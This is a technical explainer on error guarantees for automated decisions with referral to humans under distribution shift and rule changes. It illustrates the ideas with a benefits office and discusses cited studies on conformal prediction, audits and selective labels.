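Weighted conformal prediction handles a single application with an infinite ratio correctly, because the office then refers the case. But the office has to estimate the ratio, and a classifier that doesn't use document type could give a refugee's file an ordinary weight.

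The office does not know the correct outcome for any refugee, so it can only calculate a worst case. If all 800 automated decisions about refugees were wrong, selective risk would be 11.1%. If the office could recognise refugees' files and refer them all, selective risk would return to 1.76%, with an automation rate of 76%.

### An audit with unseen machines and image generators

Zhou and Wang measured how often certificates fail when new groups appear. They simulated six groups that differed in error rate and in how well the score identified errors. Random splits included all six groups in both the calibration and the test data, while grouped splits used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing.

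The table shows how often the error rate among automated cases exceeded a 10% limit in 100 trials, with the average automation rate in brackets. Delta was 10%. The uncertified rule requires only that the error rate on the calibration set be within the limit.

| Rule | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | 49% (80%) | 49% (83%) | 22% (61%) |
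| Clopper–Pearson | 0% (64%) | 27% (62%) | 1% (2%) |
| Betting | 0% (56%) | 16% (53%) | 0% (2%) |

At limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the two certified rules exceeded the limit in at most 1% of random splits but in 9% to 30% of grouped splits. At the 5% limit, the failure rate on grouped splits was close to the 10% that delta permits, but at the higher limits it was clearly above 10%. The random splits used the same data, so the missing groups caused the failures. As at the benefits office, the automation rate hardly changed.

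The uncertified rule can fail even without a shift. In Zhou and Wang's earlier simulation without groups, the rule exceeded a 5% limit in up to 73% of trials when they made errors more common.

Zhou and Wang also tested the rules on two real tasks. One was detecting faults from the sounds of seven types of machine, where the error was missing a fault. The other was detecting images made by seven image generators, where the error was accepting a generated image as real. On random splits, the uncertified rule exceeded the error limit in 20% to 68% of trials with sounds and 34% to 52% with images, while the certified rules exceeded it in at most 2%.

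With three generators held out of calibration, the error rate under the exact bound exceeded a 10% limit in 2% of trials and a 20% limit in 6%, both within delta. With machine types held out, the share of trials over the limit rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scoring methods. These audio results are weaker evidence because they required a 40% error limit; the scores were too poor to certify much below that. Even on random splits, the exact bound accepted under 1% of clips with one of the better-documented scores, and with so few accepted clips, the error rate can exceed the limit by chance.

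The overruns came from a few difficult groups. At the threshold certified for a 20% limit, fakes made up at most 2% of accepted images for the easiest generators and 23% to 30% for two of the hardest. Zhou and Wang found that the exact bound never overran when the test set included at most one of three difficult generators. It overran in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. Among the machines, valves accounted for essentially all the overruns. The exact bound overran in 63% of trials that tested on valves and in none of the others.

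Applying the strictest group's threshold to everyone, as in the last column of the table, reduced the certified rules' overruns to between 0% and 7%, but it also greatly reduced automation. The exact bound's automation rate fell from 90% to 28% at a 20% limit, and from 70% to 3% for images at a 40% limit. This threshold also has no guarantee for unseen groups, which may be harder than any known one. The office's hardest familiar type, for example, has an error rate of 10%, compared with 15% for refugees.

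### How far a model falls short of the ideal ordering

A confidence threshold works only if the model is less confident where it is more often wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model with an ideal ordering that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the model would get a share a of all cases right, and c is the automation rate, the ideal accuracy among automated cases is

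- 1, if c is at most a
- a/c, if c is greater than a.

The selective classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. Suppose the office's model would be right on 90% of familiar applications if it decided them all. With an ideal ordering, it would then make no errors at the current automation rate, so the gap is 1.76 percentage points before the refugees arrive and 3.02 points after.

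Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on tissue images for cancer detection that came from a different hospital than the training images. The gap widened as the corruption grew, and also when the hospital changed. They conclude that the models began to make wrong predictions with high confidence, so the cases remaining after abstention were no longer mainly easy ones.

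Their decomposition bounds the gap by a sum of five terms: outcomes that the input can't determine, limits of the model, poor ranking, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. The ranking term compares the cases the model accepts with the same number of cases it is most likely to get right, and equals the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of being right. Suppose the office refers 400 familiar applications on which the model is 95% likely to be right, and automates refugee applications on which it is 85% likely to be right. Swapping 400 of each would remove 40 errors, or about 0.5 points of the gap.

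Better-calibrated probabilities may not reduce this gap. Calibration here means adjusting confidence values so that, for example, the model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.90. If the adjustment doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, the office automates the same cases at any given automation rate. In tests on photographs, temperature scaling, a common method, made confidence values more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained models reduced the gap the most, because it changed the ranking.

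The decomposition can't be used to tell how much of the gap's widening under shift comes from poor ranking, because shift has its own term but also makes the ranking worse. The published bound also needs a correction. For yes-or-no outcomes, the term for the model's limits is zero whenever the model answers "yes", even if "no" is usually right. A model that always answers "yes" when that is right 10% of the time has a gap of 90 points at a 10% automation rate, but the bound is only 10 points. Comparing the model's chance of being right with that of the best possible answer would fix this.

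### Scores that detect unfamiliar cases

An office could instead measure how far each application lies from the training data and refer the distant ones. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, explain why this differs from finding errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar applications would miss the 133.7 errors on familiar ones and would refer the 680 refugee applications that the model decides correctly.

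One proposal uses a single score to detect errors on familiar cases, errors on unfamiliar cases, and cases whose correct outcome is not on the model's list. The model is always wrong on the last group, for example when a new scheme introduces a payment absent from its training data. The score is the margin between the model's two highest raw outputs, before the model converts them into probabilities. Multiplying every output by the same positive number can change how cases rank by their highest probability, but not how they rank by margin.

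*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) adds scores based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. The lemma implies that the best score is the ratio between the density of cases the model gets right and the density of cases it gets wrong. One of the paper's scores approximates this ratio by comparing a case's distance to the nearest training cases the model got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong.

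The next table gives the distance from the ideal ordering, averaged over all automation rates. An ideal ordering scores 0, and a random one would score 1. The photograph columns average over the original ImageNet test set and mixtures of it with shifted images, such as sketches. The reviews come from a shifted test set of Amazon product reviews.

| Score | Photographs, CLIP model | Photographs, EVA model | Product reviews |
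|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages (Mahalanobis) | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Distance to nearest training cases | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Highest probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Nearest right cases against nearest wrong ones | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| The last two combined | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

The two scores that measure only unfamiliarity did worse than the model's highest probability in every column. Using right and wrong training cases separately helped a lot, and combining this with the margin helped further. On the reviews, however, the combination was barely better than the highest probability.

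These tests only partly resemble the refugees' situation, because every correct outcome was on the model's list. Comparing distances may also fail for a completely new group, because a file about equally far from the right and the wrong training cases gets a middling score whether or not the model's prediction is correct. The office may do better with a simple rule that refers any file containing a type of document absent from the calibration set.

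The rule could miss some refugee applications and still bring selective risk back to 2%. If it never flags a familiar file, and the refugee applications it misses still have a 15% error rate, it would need to flag about 82% of the 800 that the model now automates. The office can calculate this share only if it knows that error rate.

### A guarantee for any covariate shift

None of these scores comes with a limit on error for a new group. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that abstention can provide one, even if the new cases have nothing in common with the old. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones:

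1. Train a decision rule that makes no errors on the old cases.
2. Search for another rule that also fits every old case but disagrees with the trained rule on many new ones.
3. Refer all cases on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees on more than a small share, epsilon, of the new cases that remain.

For example, one rule might treat the refugees' papers like a passport, and another might treat them as a missing document. Both rules fit every old application, because none contained such papers. The rules give different results for the refugees, so the algorithm refers their applications.

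The search includes the correct rule. If the trained rule accepted and got wrong more than epsilon of the new cases, the correct rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the search would continue. The algorithm never refers a training case, because all the rules agree on those. Each round refers more than epsilon of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/epsilon rounds.

The proof requires that:

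- The shift is purely a covariate shift.
- The correct rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity.
- The office has a batch of new files before it decides which ones to automate.

With n labelled old cases and n unlabelled new ones, let

epsilon* = √(8 × d × ln(2n)/n) + 8 × ln(16/delta)/n,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of rules is. With probability at least 1 − delta, marginal risk in the target is at most 2 × epsilon*, and the referral rate in the source is at most epsilon*.

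This guarantee limits marginal risk, not selective risk, and requires far more data than the office has. A linear rule based on nine numbers has a VC dimension of 10. To limit marginal risk to 2% with a delta of 10%, the formula requires about 14 million labelled applications, more than a century's worth. The constants may be improvable, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the sum of the two rates can't in general shrink faster than the square root of d/n. Without a shift, error can shrink roughly in proportion to d/n.

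The method does not guarantee a fixed limit on the referral rate in the target, which can exceed the source rate by as much as the total variation distance. For the office, that distance is at least 10 percentage points. Referrals of familiar kinds of case are limited more tightly. If no familiar kind has become more than 2.5 times as common, a 1% referral rate in the source means that referred familiar cases make up at most 2.5% of new applications.

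The requirement of a perfect rule is also hard to relax. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases in both source and target, no method can guarantee that error in the target and referrals in the source are both below 3.5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known guarantee for imperfect rules. In this example, that guarantee would still allow a marginal risk of about 11% in the target with a 20% referral rate in the source.

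Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the idea on handwriting. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, and a second model to tell old images from new ones. Referring the images that looked new gave low error with few referrals of familiar letters, both when half the test images were capitals and when half were nearly identical copies of images the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of only 0.8% with the capitals, but it failed on the copies because its decisions to accept an image did not use the new batch. An office could have the same problem if an advice service submitted thousands of applications on one form that the model misreads, since each application might look normal even though the cluster would look unusual.

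### Making the search practical

Rejectron has to find the rule with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long to compute even for simple classes of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that, under standard assumptions, learning with this kind of abstention is harder than ordinary learning from error-free labels but easier than learning with arbitrary label errors.

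Later algorithms are faster because they assume that the training data follow a convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for linear rules when the training data follow a standard normal distribution. For a fixed accuracy, its running time is polynomial in the number of variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues handle rules that list alternative conditions, such as "refuse if savings are too high, or if the applicant lives abroad and has no local employer". For s alternatives and d yes-or-no facts, they cut the running time from roughly d^(√s) to d^k, where k is of order log²(s). But they assume that every combination of facts is equally common in the training data, which would not be true of benefit applications.

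Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether to reject an entire new caseload is computationally as hard as deciding whether to reject each case individually. Without assumptions about the training data, even for linear rules, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing problem that most researchers believe has no efficient solution. An algorithm can avoid this obstacle for linear rules if it can obtain the correct answers for cases it chooses, but at the office this would require caseworkers to rule on invented applications.

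*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, such as checking an identity, calculating income and setting a payment. The system follows one policy only while a small set of others, all consistent with past expert decisions, agree on the next step. It rarely stops under the old conditions, and under new ones it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. It needs records of the situations experts met under the new conditions, but not of what they did.

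The new group can be worse off even when the guarantee holds. If the office referred every refugee, refugees would get fewer wrong automated decisions, but they might wait longer than other applicants. That includes the 680 refugees a month whom the model would have decided correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can be harmful, and that the option to abstain may discourage organisations from collecting representative data. When existing data leave out a group, they recommend collecting more diverse data even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

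## When the decision rules change

Suppose Parliament amends the benefit rules in a way that reverses the correct outcome in 5% of the routine applications that the office automates. For simplicity, assume that each decision is a yes or a no and that the reversals are independent of whether the model was right.

The office automates 6,650 routine applications a month, so the amendment reverses the correct decision on about 332 of them. The model was right on 99% of these before the amendment, so the change adds 329 errors and removes about 3. Routine errors rise from 66.5 to 392, and total errors from 148.5 to 474. Selective risk rises from 1.76% to 5.6%.

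An amendment that reversed the outcome in just 0.3% of automated routine applications would break the 2% limit, because the office was 20.5 errors a month below it.

The applications, the scores and the automation rate stay the same, so monitoring them doesn't detect the rule change. Reweighting doesn't help either, because every density ratio is 1 when the applications are unchanged, and the estimate stays at 1.76%.

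The amendment changes only 3.3% of all applications. At a total variation distance of 3.3%, the earlier worst-case formula allows a selective risk of up to 5.7%, and the actual risk is almost that high. When the mix of applications changed, the actual risk was far below the limit for that shift's distance. A rule change raises selective risk more for a given distance because it directly makes correct automated decisions wrong.

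A model may also stay confident after an amendment. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on statutory amendments that postdated their training, without letting them look anything up. ChatGPT-5.1 got about 40% of outcomes right, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and none of its legal reasoning was correct. The models rarely signalled uncertainty and mostly applied the old provisions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three chatbots scored 50% to 70% on questions about a 2018 amendment and related case law, compared with 80% to 100% on basic contract law. Only ten questions covered the amendment, so one answer moves a score by ten points.

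### Two worlds with the same records

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of this kind of data can solve the problem. The proof has three premises:

- The office knows every file and score so far, which cases it chose to audit, and every correct outcome that has arrived.
- It automates some current cases whose correct outcomes have not arrived.
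- Nothing restricts how those missing outcomes relate to what the office knows.

Any records the office might have could come from either of two worlds: one in which every current automated decision with a missing outcome is right, and one in which every such decision is wrong. Because the records are the same in both worlds, the office makes the same decisions and issues the same certificate. Any certificate with a limit below 100% is false in the second world.

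The argument doesn't depend on the second world being extreme. Until outcomes under the new rule arrive, a world with the amendment and a selective risk of 5.6% also produces the same records as a world without the amendment and a risk of 1.76%. To certify anything about current decisions, the office has to assume something about how much can change. The next table shows what it can certify under different assumptions.

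| Assumption | What the office can conclude about current error |
|---|---|
| None | It could be anything from 0% to 100% |
| The same file is as likely as before to deserve each outcome | An estimate, by reweighting old cases |
| Cases with the same outcome look as they did before | An estimate, after working out the new outcome frequencies |
| Error rises by at most a set amount per month | At most the old error plus that amount times the age of the evidence |
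| At most a set share of correct outcomes changes | Marginal risk is at most the old marginal risk plus that share |

Deng combines the monthly allowance with regular audits. Suppose the office assumes that selective risk rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, and its evidence is six months old on average. To certify a risk of at most 2% today, it must show that the old risk was at most 1.4%. If the evidence were 20 months old on average, the allowance would use up the whole 2% limit.

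If the office sets the allowance too low, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall times the average age of the evidence. With a true rate of 0.3 points a month, the real limit in this example would be 3.2% instead of 2%. Setting the allowance too high preserves the guarantee but reduces automation. A monthly allowance suits gradual change better than a sudden change such as a new law. To cover the amendment's jump of almost 3.9 points with evidence six months old, the office would need a total allowance larger than its 2% limit, so it could automate nothing.

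### What more files without outcomes can't settle

Prediction sets that must cover each outcome separately have a similar problem. The earlier result from Han and colleagues means that the office can't determine which thresholds it needs, even with unlimited labelled old cases and unlimited unlabelled new ones. The office could guarantee coverage by putting every outcome in every set, but it would then refer every case.

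Suppose 10% of applicants have savings between €10,000 and €16,000. All of them should be paid if the savings limit is €16,000 and refused if it is €10,000. Another 5% should be refused under either limit, and the model rates refusal as clearly more plausible than payment for them.

In the second world, 15 in every 100 applications should be refused. To cover 90% of them, the office can miss at most 1.5 on average, so it must include refusal in the sets of at least 8.5 of the 10 applicants with middling savings. A method that uses only the files produces the same sets in the first world, where including refusal for these applicants is unnecessary. If a set also contains a payment, the application goes to a person.

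The theorem applies when nothing links the old outcomes to the new ones. It doesn't rule out methods that assume covariate shift, label shift or a limited change, since each assumption excludes some of the possible worlds.

### A limit on how much outcomes can change

Ai and Ren (*Not all distributional shifts are equal*, 2025) separate a change in the files from a change in the outcomes for given files. They correct for the first by reweighting, because the office can estimate it from unlabelled files. For the second, they assume the change is no larger than a limit, rho, and raise the calibration level to cover the worst change within that limit.

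The calculation is simplest with total variation distance. If rho is 0.05 and the office wants 90% coverage, it calibrates for 95%. If the files themselves have not changed, this means using the 950th of its 999 scores instead of the 900th. Ai and Ren's experiments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, for which a rho of 0.01 raises a 90% target to 93.7%.

Their theorem requires the limit to hold for almost every kind of file. Whether the amendment satisfies this depends on whether the files record the fact that determines the reversals. If no file records it, each automated routine file has a 5% chance of a reversed outcome, and a rho of 0.05 is enough. If the reversals depend on savings, which every file records, the outcome is certain to change for the affected files and certain not to for the others. Rho would then have to be 1, and every prediction set would contain every outcome.

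When change is measured by total variation distance, average coverage can't fall by more than the average change, so a limit on the average change would be enough to protect it. The average in this example is 3.3%, but the office would still have to know it in advance.

If rho is too small, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. With total variation distance, an office that assumes rho is 0.02 when it is actually 0.05 has guaranteed coverage of 87% instead of 90%, before any loss from errors in the weights. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit for rho from a small number of new cases with known outcomes. Without such cases, the office can compute prediction sets for several values of rho and choose a compromise between protection and set size. This shows how much larger the sets become with more protection, but not how much protection the office needs.

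In one test, Ai and Ren calibrated a model on income data from New York and used it to predict whether people in South Dakota earned over $50,000. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its 80% coverage target, and reweighting alone recovered only part of the lost coverage. Their method came close to the target for a wide range of rho, while robust calibration, which guards against changes in files and outcomes together, gave much larger prediction sets than necessary. Their method's performance is encouraging for moderate differences between populations, but an amendment that reverses every outcome in one small group would be a harder test.

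A low error limit leaves little room for such protection. With a 2% limit, the office has to bring marginal risk down to 1% beforehand if up to 1% of all correct outcomes might change. If up to 2% might change, the model can't make any errors at all beforehand.

### When the order of cases stays the same

Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow a change of any size but assume that it preserves the order of cases. If one application was more likely than another to deserve refusal before the change, it still is afterwards. This is plausible if caseworkers become stricter with everyone, but false if Parliament lowers the savings limit, because an applicant with €12,000 and perfect papers, who clearly qualified before, is now more likely to deserve refusal than many borderline applicants.

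If the order holds, the old model's scores remain useful and only the thresholds need to change. Wang and Qiao set a threshold for each outcome using many old cases and a few new ones with known outcomes. They weight each case by how much more common its kind of file has become among cases with that outcome.

The proof of coverage requires these weights to be correct. The assumption about order instead lets the old model produce sets about as small as a new model would. Under the savings amendment, the weights fail because no earlier refusal had middling savings and perfect papers, which makes the ratio for such files infinite.

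In simulations with a 90% target, the method's coverage averaged 93.2% with the true weights and 90.3% with estimated weights, compared with 81.1% for ordinary weighting with estimated weights. The published formula treats the new case's unknown score as the best possible instead of the worst, so a case with a very large weight could get an empty prediction set when it should get a full one. An office would need to correct this error before relying on the formula.

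### Deciding old cases again under the new text

An announced amendment gives the office the text of the new rules, which none of these theorems use as data. Before the amendment takes effect, caseworkers can decide the 999 calibration cases again under the new rules. If applicants don't change their behaviour, the old files with their new outcomes are exchangeable with future cases, and the usual guarantees hold again.

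The office would probably find that it can't keep its threshold. The model automates about 844 of the 999 cases and would now get about 47 of those wrong, while the exact binomial bound allows at most 11 errors. Programmers could add the new savings limit to the system and test the result on the same cases, if they hadn't used those cases to design the change.

The old files must contain the facts that the new rule depends on. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains that its old rules for classifying workplace injuries coded an explosion that began as a fire only as a fire, while the new rules put explosions first. The old code alone doesn't show whether there was an explosion, so someone has to read the report again. Where the new version merges several codes into one, as it does for needlestick injuries, a computer can convert the old codes. After the conversion described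 earlier, BLS automated a smaller share of its codes.

ONS, Britain's statistics office, made this kind of comparison before changing its software and rules for coding causes of death. It coded 42,413 deaths from 2017 both ways, taking one week from each quarter to avoid seasonal effects. Over 98% stayed in the same broad category. But deaths attributed to infections fell by 19.8%, from 430 to 345, largely because the new rules more often attribute a death from sepsis to an earlier illness. Deaths from nervous system diseases rose by 5.8%. In a separate test, the share of deaths that the software coded automatically rose from 76.7% to 80.4%, so the automation rate did not reveal a problem with old outcomes. ONS made the same comparison for its next software version in 2022.

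Caseworkers must also interpret the new rule as later decision-makers will, and the correct interpretation can take years to settle. A British disability benefit case concerned when encouragement from another person counts as "social support". According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), a tribunal ruled in April 2016, the Supreme Court ruled in July 2019, and new guidance took effect in September 2020. The department then reviewed entitlement going back to the tribunal's decision. An office calibrating on cases from those four years would have used some outcomes that were later found to be wrong.

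The share of affected outcomes is also hard to guess. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 350,000 cases after this ruling and paid arrears in 48,000, or 14%. After another ruling on the same benefit, it reviewed 44,000 cases and paid arrears in fewer than 100. In both exercises, the department selected cases that the ruling might affect, and people made all the decisions, so neither figure is an error rate for automated decisions. An office also could not rely on claimants to find the affected cases. When DWP wrote to about 275,000 people in one group, about 4,800 asked for a review.

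### Referring the affected cases

If the office can recognise the 332 affected applications, it can refer them all. The model then decides 8,118 applications and gets 145 wrong, a selective risk of 1.79%. The automation rate falls only from 84.5% to 81.2%.

The old certificate covered a different group of automated cases, so the office has to remove the affected kinds from its calibration set and recalculate. It doesn't need new outcomes, because the remaining applications are exchangeable with the old calibration cases of the same kinds.

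The office must recognise nearly all of the 332 affected cases, because almost every one it misses becomes an error. It can miss about 17 and still keep the selective risk within 2%. Referring a wider group is safer if the office can identify one that is sure to contain all the affected cases. If they all fall within a recognisable fifth of the automated routine applications, referring that fifth gives a selective risk of 1.90% and an automation rate of 71%.

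Referring every routine application would be a mistake, because the model would still decide 1,800 self-employed and cross-border applications and get 82 of them wrong, a selective risk of 4.6%.

### Recalibrating after the effective date

The office could instead wait for the amendment to take effect, have people decide a random sample of new applications, and calibrate on those. The sample must include applications that the model would have decided automatically, because the cases it refers to people are unusually doubtful. A new set of 999 cases is about a tenth of one month's applications. Until the set is ready, the office needs another safeguard, such as referring all applications of the affected types to people.

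Cases from the first weeks after a rule change may also be unusual. Some people hurry to apply before the change, others wait for it, and caseworkers are still learning the new text. The sample is exchangeable with later cases only once applications and practice have settled.

This is the only one of the three responses that accounts for how applicants react. If people with savings above the new limit simply stop applying, the mix of files changes, and the office can decide the old cases again and then reweight them. But suppose half of the 332 affected applicants move money to relatives and report savings just under the limit, and the new rule counts that money as theirs. They should be refused, but their files look like those of applicants who deserve a payment. Even if the office refers every file that shows savings above the limit, selective risk is about 3.8%. Reweighting can't correct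 this, because the correct decision for the same file has changed.

| Response | Restores exchangeability if | When applicants respond to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decide old cases again | Files hold the necessary facts and the reading of the rule is right | Needs reweighting; fails if the same file now deserves a different outcome |
| Refer affected types | The office recognises them and the other types are unchanged | Fails if affected cases come to look unaffected |
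| Recalibrate on new cases | Applications and practice have settled | Works once the response has settled |

### Changes without an effective date

Practice can also change gradually, for example if caseworkers become more willing to accept a bank statement in place of a payslip. Then there is no new text to apply and no date after which to start collecting cases. Even written law changes often. Most of the Thai court decisions that *NitiBench+* (2026) examined cite provisions that legislators have since amended or repealed. Not every amendment would alter the outcome, but an office that keeps its calibration cases for years can't assume that their outcomes are still correct.

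One check is to give current caseworkers a random sample of 230 old files without the old outcomes. If every decision matches the old outcome, the office can be 90% confident that at most 1% of outcomes have changed for that mix of files. Even a 1% change could raise marginal risk from 1.49% to 2.49%. A perfect match is also unlikely, because two caseworkers can disagree about a file even when practice hasn't changed. The office could estimate this disagreement by having two current caseworkers decide some of the files independently.

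## Renewing the guarantee with audits of automated decisions

Old files can't show how the model performs on this month's applications, so the benefits office needs correct outcomes for current cases. Caseworkers decide 1,550 referred applications every month, but the office refers only applications on which the model's confidence is low, so their outcomes don't show how accurate the model is on the applications it decides automatically.

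Suppose again that the model's proposals are right for 90% of all applications. Of the 1,000 wrong proposals a month, about 851 concern referred applications. The model is therefore wrong on 55% of the referred applications and 1.76% of the automated ones. If the office used the caseworkers' results to estimate the error rate of automated decisions, its estimate would be about thirty times too high.

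Referred cases can also fail to reveal a rise in errors among automated decisions. The amendment in the earlier example more than tripled selective risk, but if it affected no referred applications, caseworkers would still disagree with 55% of the proposals they saw.

### Selective labels

This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from microlending. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so it could check an AI system's refusals of those loans but not the system's approvals of people the officers had refused. If such people made up 10% of applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted.

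The benefits office is better placed than a lender to audit automated decisions, because a caseworker can still decide an application after the model has, whereas a refused loan never produces a repayment record.

Reweighting the referred cases wouldn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this setting, even if the records contain everything that influenced past decisions. These corrections typically divide by the probability that a case's outcome becomes known, which is zero for automated cases.

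*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the known outcomes are enough to produce a single estimate instead of a range. First, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome becomes known must not depend on the outcome itself. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of its outcome becoming known. Random audits of automated decisions meet both conditions by design.

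### Random audits with known probabilities

The simplest design gives every automated decision the same chance of an audit. With a 10% chance, the office would audit about 845 decisions a month and find about 15 errors. The share of errors among the audited decisions is an unbiased estimate of selective risk, and the exact binomial bound applies to it.

An office may prefer to audit doubtful cases more often. Suppose it audits 5% of its 8,000 clearest automated applications and half of the next 450.

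| Automated applications | Errors | Audit probability | Audits | Errors found | Errors found / probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clearest | 80 | 5% | 400 | 4 | 80 |
| Next 450 | 68.5 | 50% | 225 | 34.25 | 68.5 |
| All 8,450 | 148.5 | | 625 | 38.25 | 148.5 |

The raw error rate among audited cases is 6.1%. Dividing each group's errors by its audit probability gives the correct total of 148.5 errors, a rate of 1.76%.

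Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that the raw average can stay wrong however many audits an organisation makes, if a case's score affects its chance of an audit. The weighted average is unbiased if the office records each probability and never sets it to zero. Their own estimator starts from a cheap guess F for every case, such as the model's estimated probability of error. For each case it computes

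F + S × (L − F) / π,

where S is 1 if the office audits the case and 0 otherwise, L is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 otherwise, and π is the audit probability. It then averages the results. A good guess makes the estimate more precise, and a bad one doesn't bias it.

For a fixed number of audits, the most precise design makes each group's audit probability proportional to the square root of the guess's average squared error in that group. If the guess F is always zero, that average is the group's error rate. With 625 audits, the office would audit 25% of the doubtful group and 6.4% of the clear one. Equal probabilities would require about 820 audits for the same precision. In simulations where the task was to find the best of several systems, Ao and colleagues cut total costs by 48–50% compared with equal probabilities.

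Very low audit probabilities make the estimate unstable. If the office audited only 0.5% of the clearest applications, it would find no errors among them in two months out of three, and any error it did find would count as 200 errors.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar design for research records labelled by AI. A person reads every record that the model flags or marks as ambiguous, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is meant to reveal cases that the model wrongly left unflagged, so it has to be large enough to contain some of them. In one example, a pilot of 400 records found only four such cases, too few for a conclusion.

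### When auditors make mistakes

These methods treat the auditor's decision as the correct outcome. But Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) show in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* that if a share of the recorded outcomes is randomly wrong, even a perfect model appears to make errors at that rate.

Suppose decisions are yes or no, and auditors get 1% of cases wrong, whether or not the model was right. The model's true error rate of 1.76% then looks like 2.7%, so the office would fail its 2% limit. Auditing more cases would reduce the sampling error but leave this bias.

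The opposite mistake, overlooking real errors, is more dangerous. Auditors who see the model's proposal and tend to agree with it may miss 40% of its errors, so a true error rate of 3% would look like 1.8%. The office can reduce this risk by hiding the proposal until the auditor has decided.

If f is the share of correct decisions that auditors mark as wrong, and m is the share of wrong decisions that they accept, then

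true error rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f and m both at 1%, the correction turns an observed 2.7% back into 1.76%. If the office believed f was 0.5%, it would get 2.3% instead. To use this correction with a 2% limit, the office must know f to within a small fraction of a percentage point, which requires several people to decide many cases independently.

### A certificate that expires

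Even perfect audits describe past decisions. Deng's framework of August 2026, called freshness-constrained audit capacity, combines audits with the allowance for change described earlier. It was designed for fraud teams, which approve some transactions automatically, block others and send the rest to analysts. In outline, a team

1. audits transactions at random, with the same known probability for each
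2. waits until the correct outcomes arrive
3. computes an upper bound on past error for each possible threshold
4. adds the allowed change per day, multiplied by the average age of the evidence
5. automates only where the total is within the limit, and leaves everything else to analysts.

The team must fix the thresholds, the evidence period, and the allowance before it sees any audit results. It also divides delta across all the thresholds, both automatic actions, and all decision dates.

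If the audits find no errors, a single test needs

n = ln(delta) / ln(1 − (alpha − allowance))

audits, rounded up. With a 2% limit and 95% confidence, that is 149 without an allowance and 299 with an allowance of one percentage point.

These are best cases. With a true selective risk of 1.76%, the benefits office has only a 7% chance of finding no errors in 149 audits. With a one-point allowance, the past risk would have to be below 1%, so the office could almost never certify its current threshold.

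Using older audits gives the office more data but requires a larger allowance for a rise in risk since those audits. Suppose the office uses the more cautious thresholds, which automate 7,850 applications a month with a selective risk of 1.15%. It audits 10% of these applications, waits a month for outcomes and allows for the risk to rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The table shows typical results for one test at 95% confidence.

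| Months of audits used | Audits | Bound on past risk | Allowance (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 2.0% | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2,355 | 1.6% | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 4,710 | 1.4% | 0.35 | 1.8% |
| 24 | 18,840 | 1.3% | 1.25 | 2.5% |

Three or six months of audits would support a 2% certificate. One month provides too little data, and the evidence from 24 months is too old.

### Results on three streams of transactions

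Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, processing each in time order. The data already contained the outcomes, so Deng simulated the audits by revealing only the audited outcomes, after a delay of three time periods. The table gives averages over ten random selections of audits, with no allowance for change.

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transfers |
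| Time period | Day | Hour | Dataset's own time step |
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automation rate | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Human review | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.9% |

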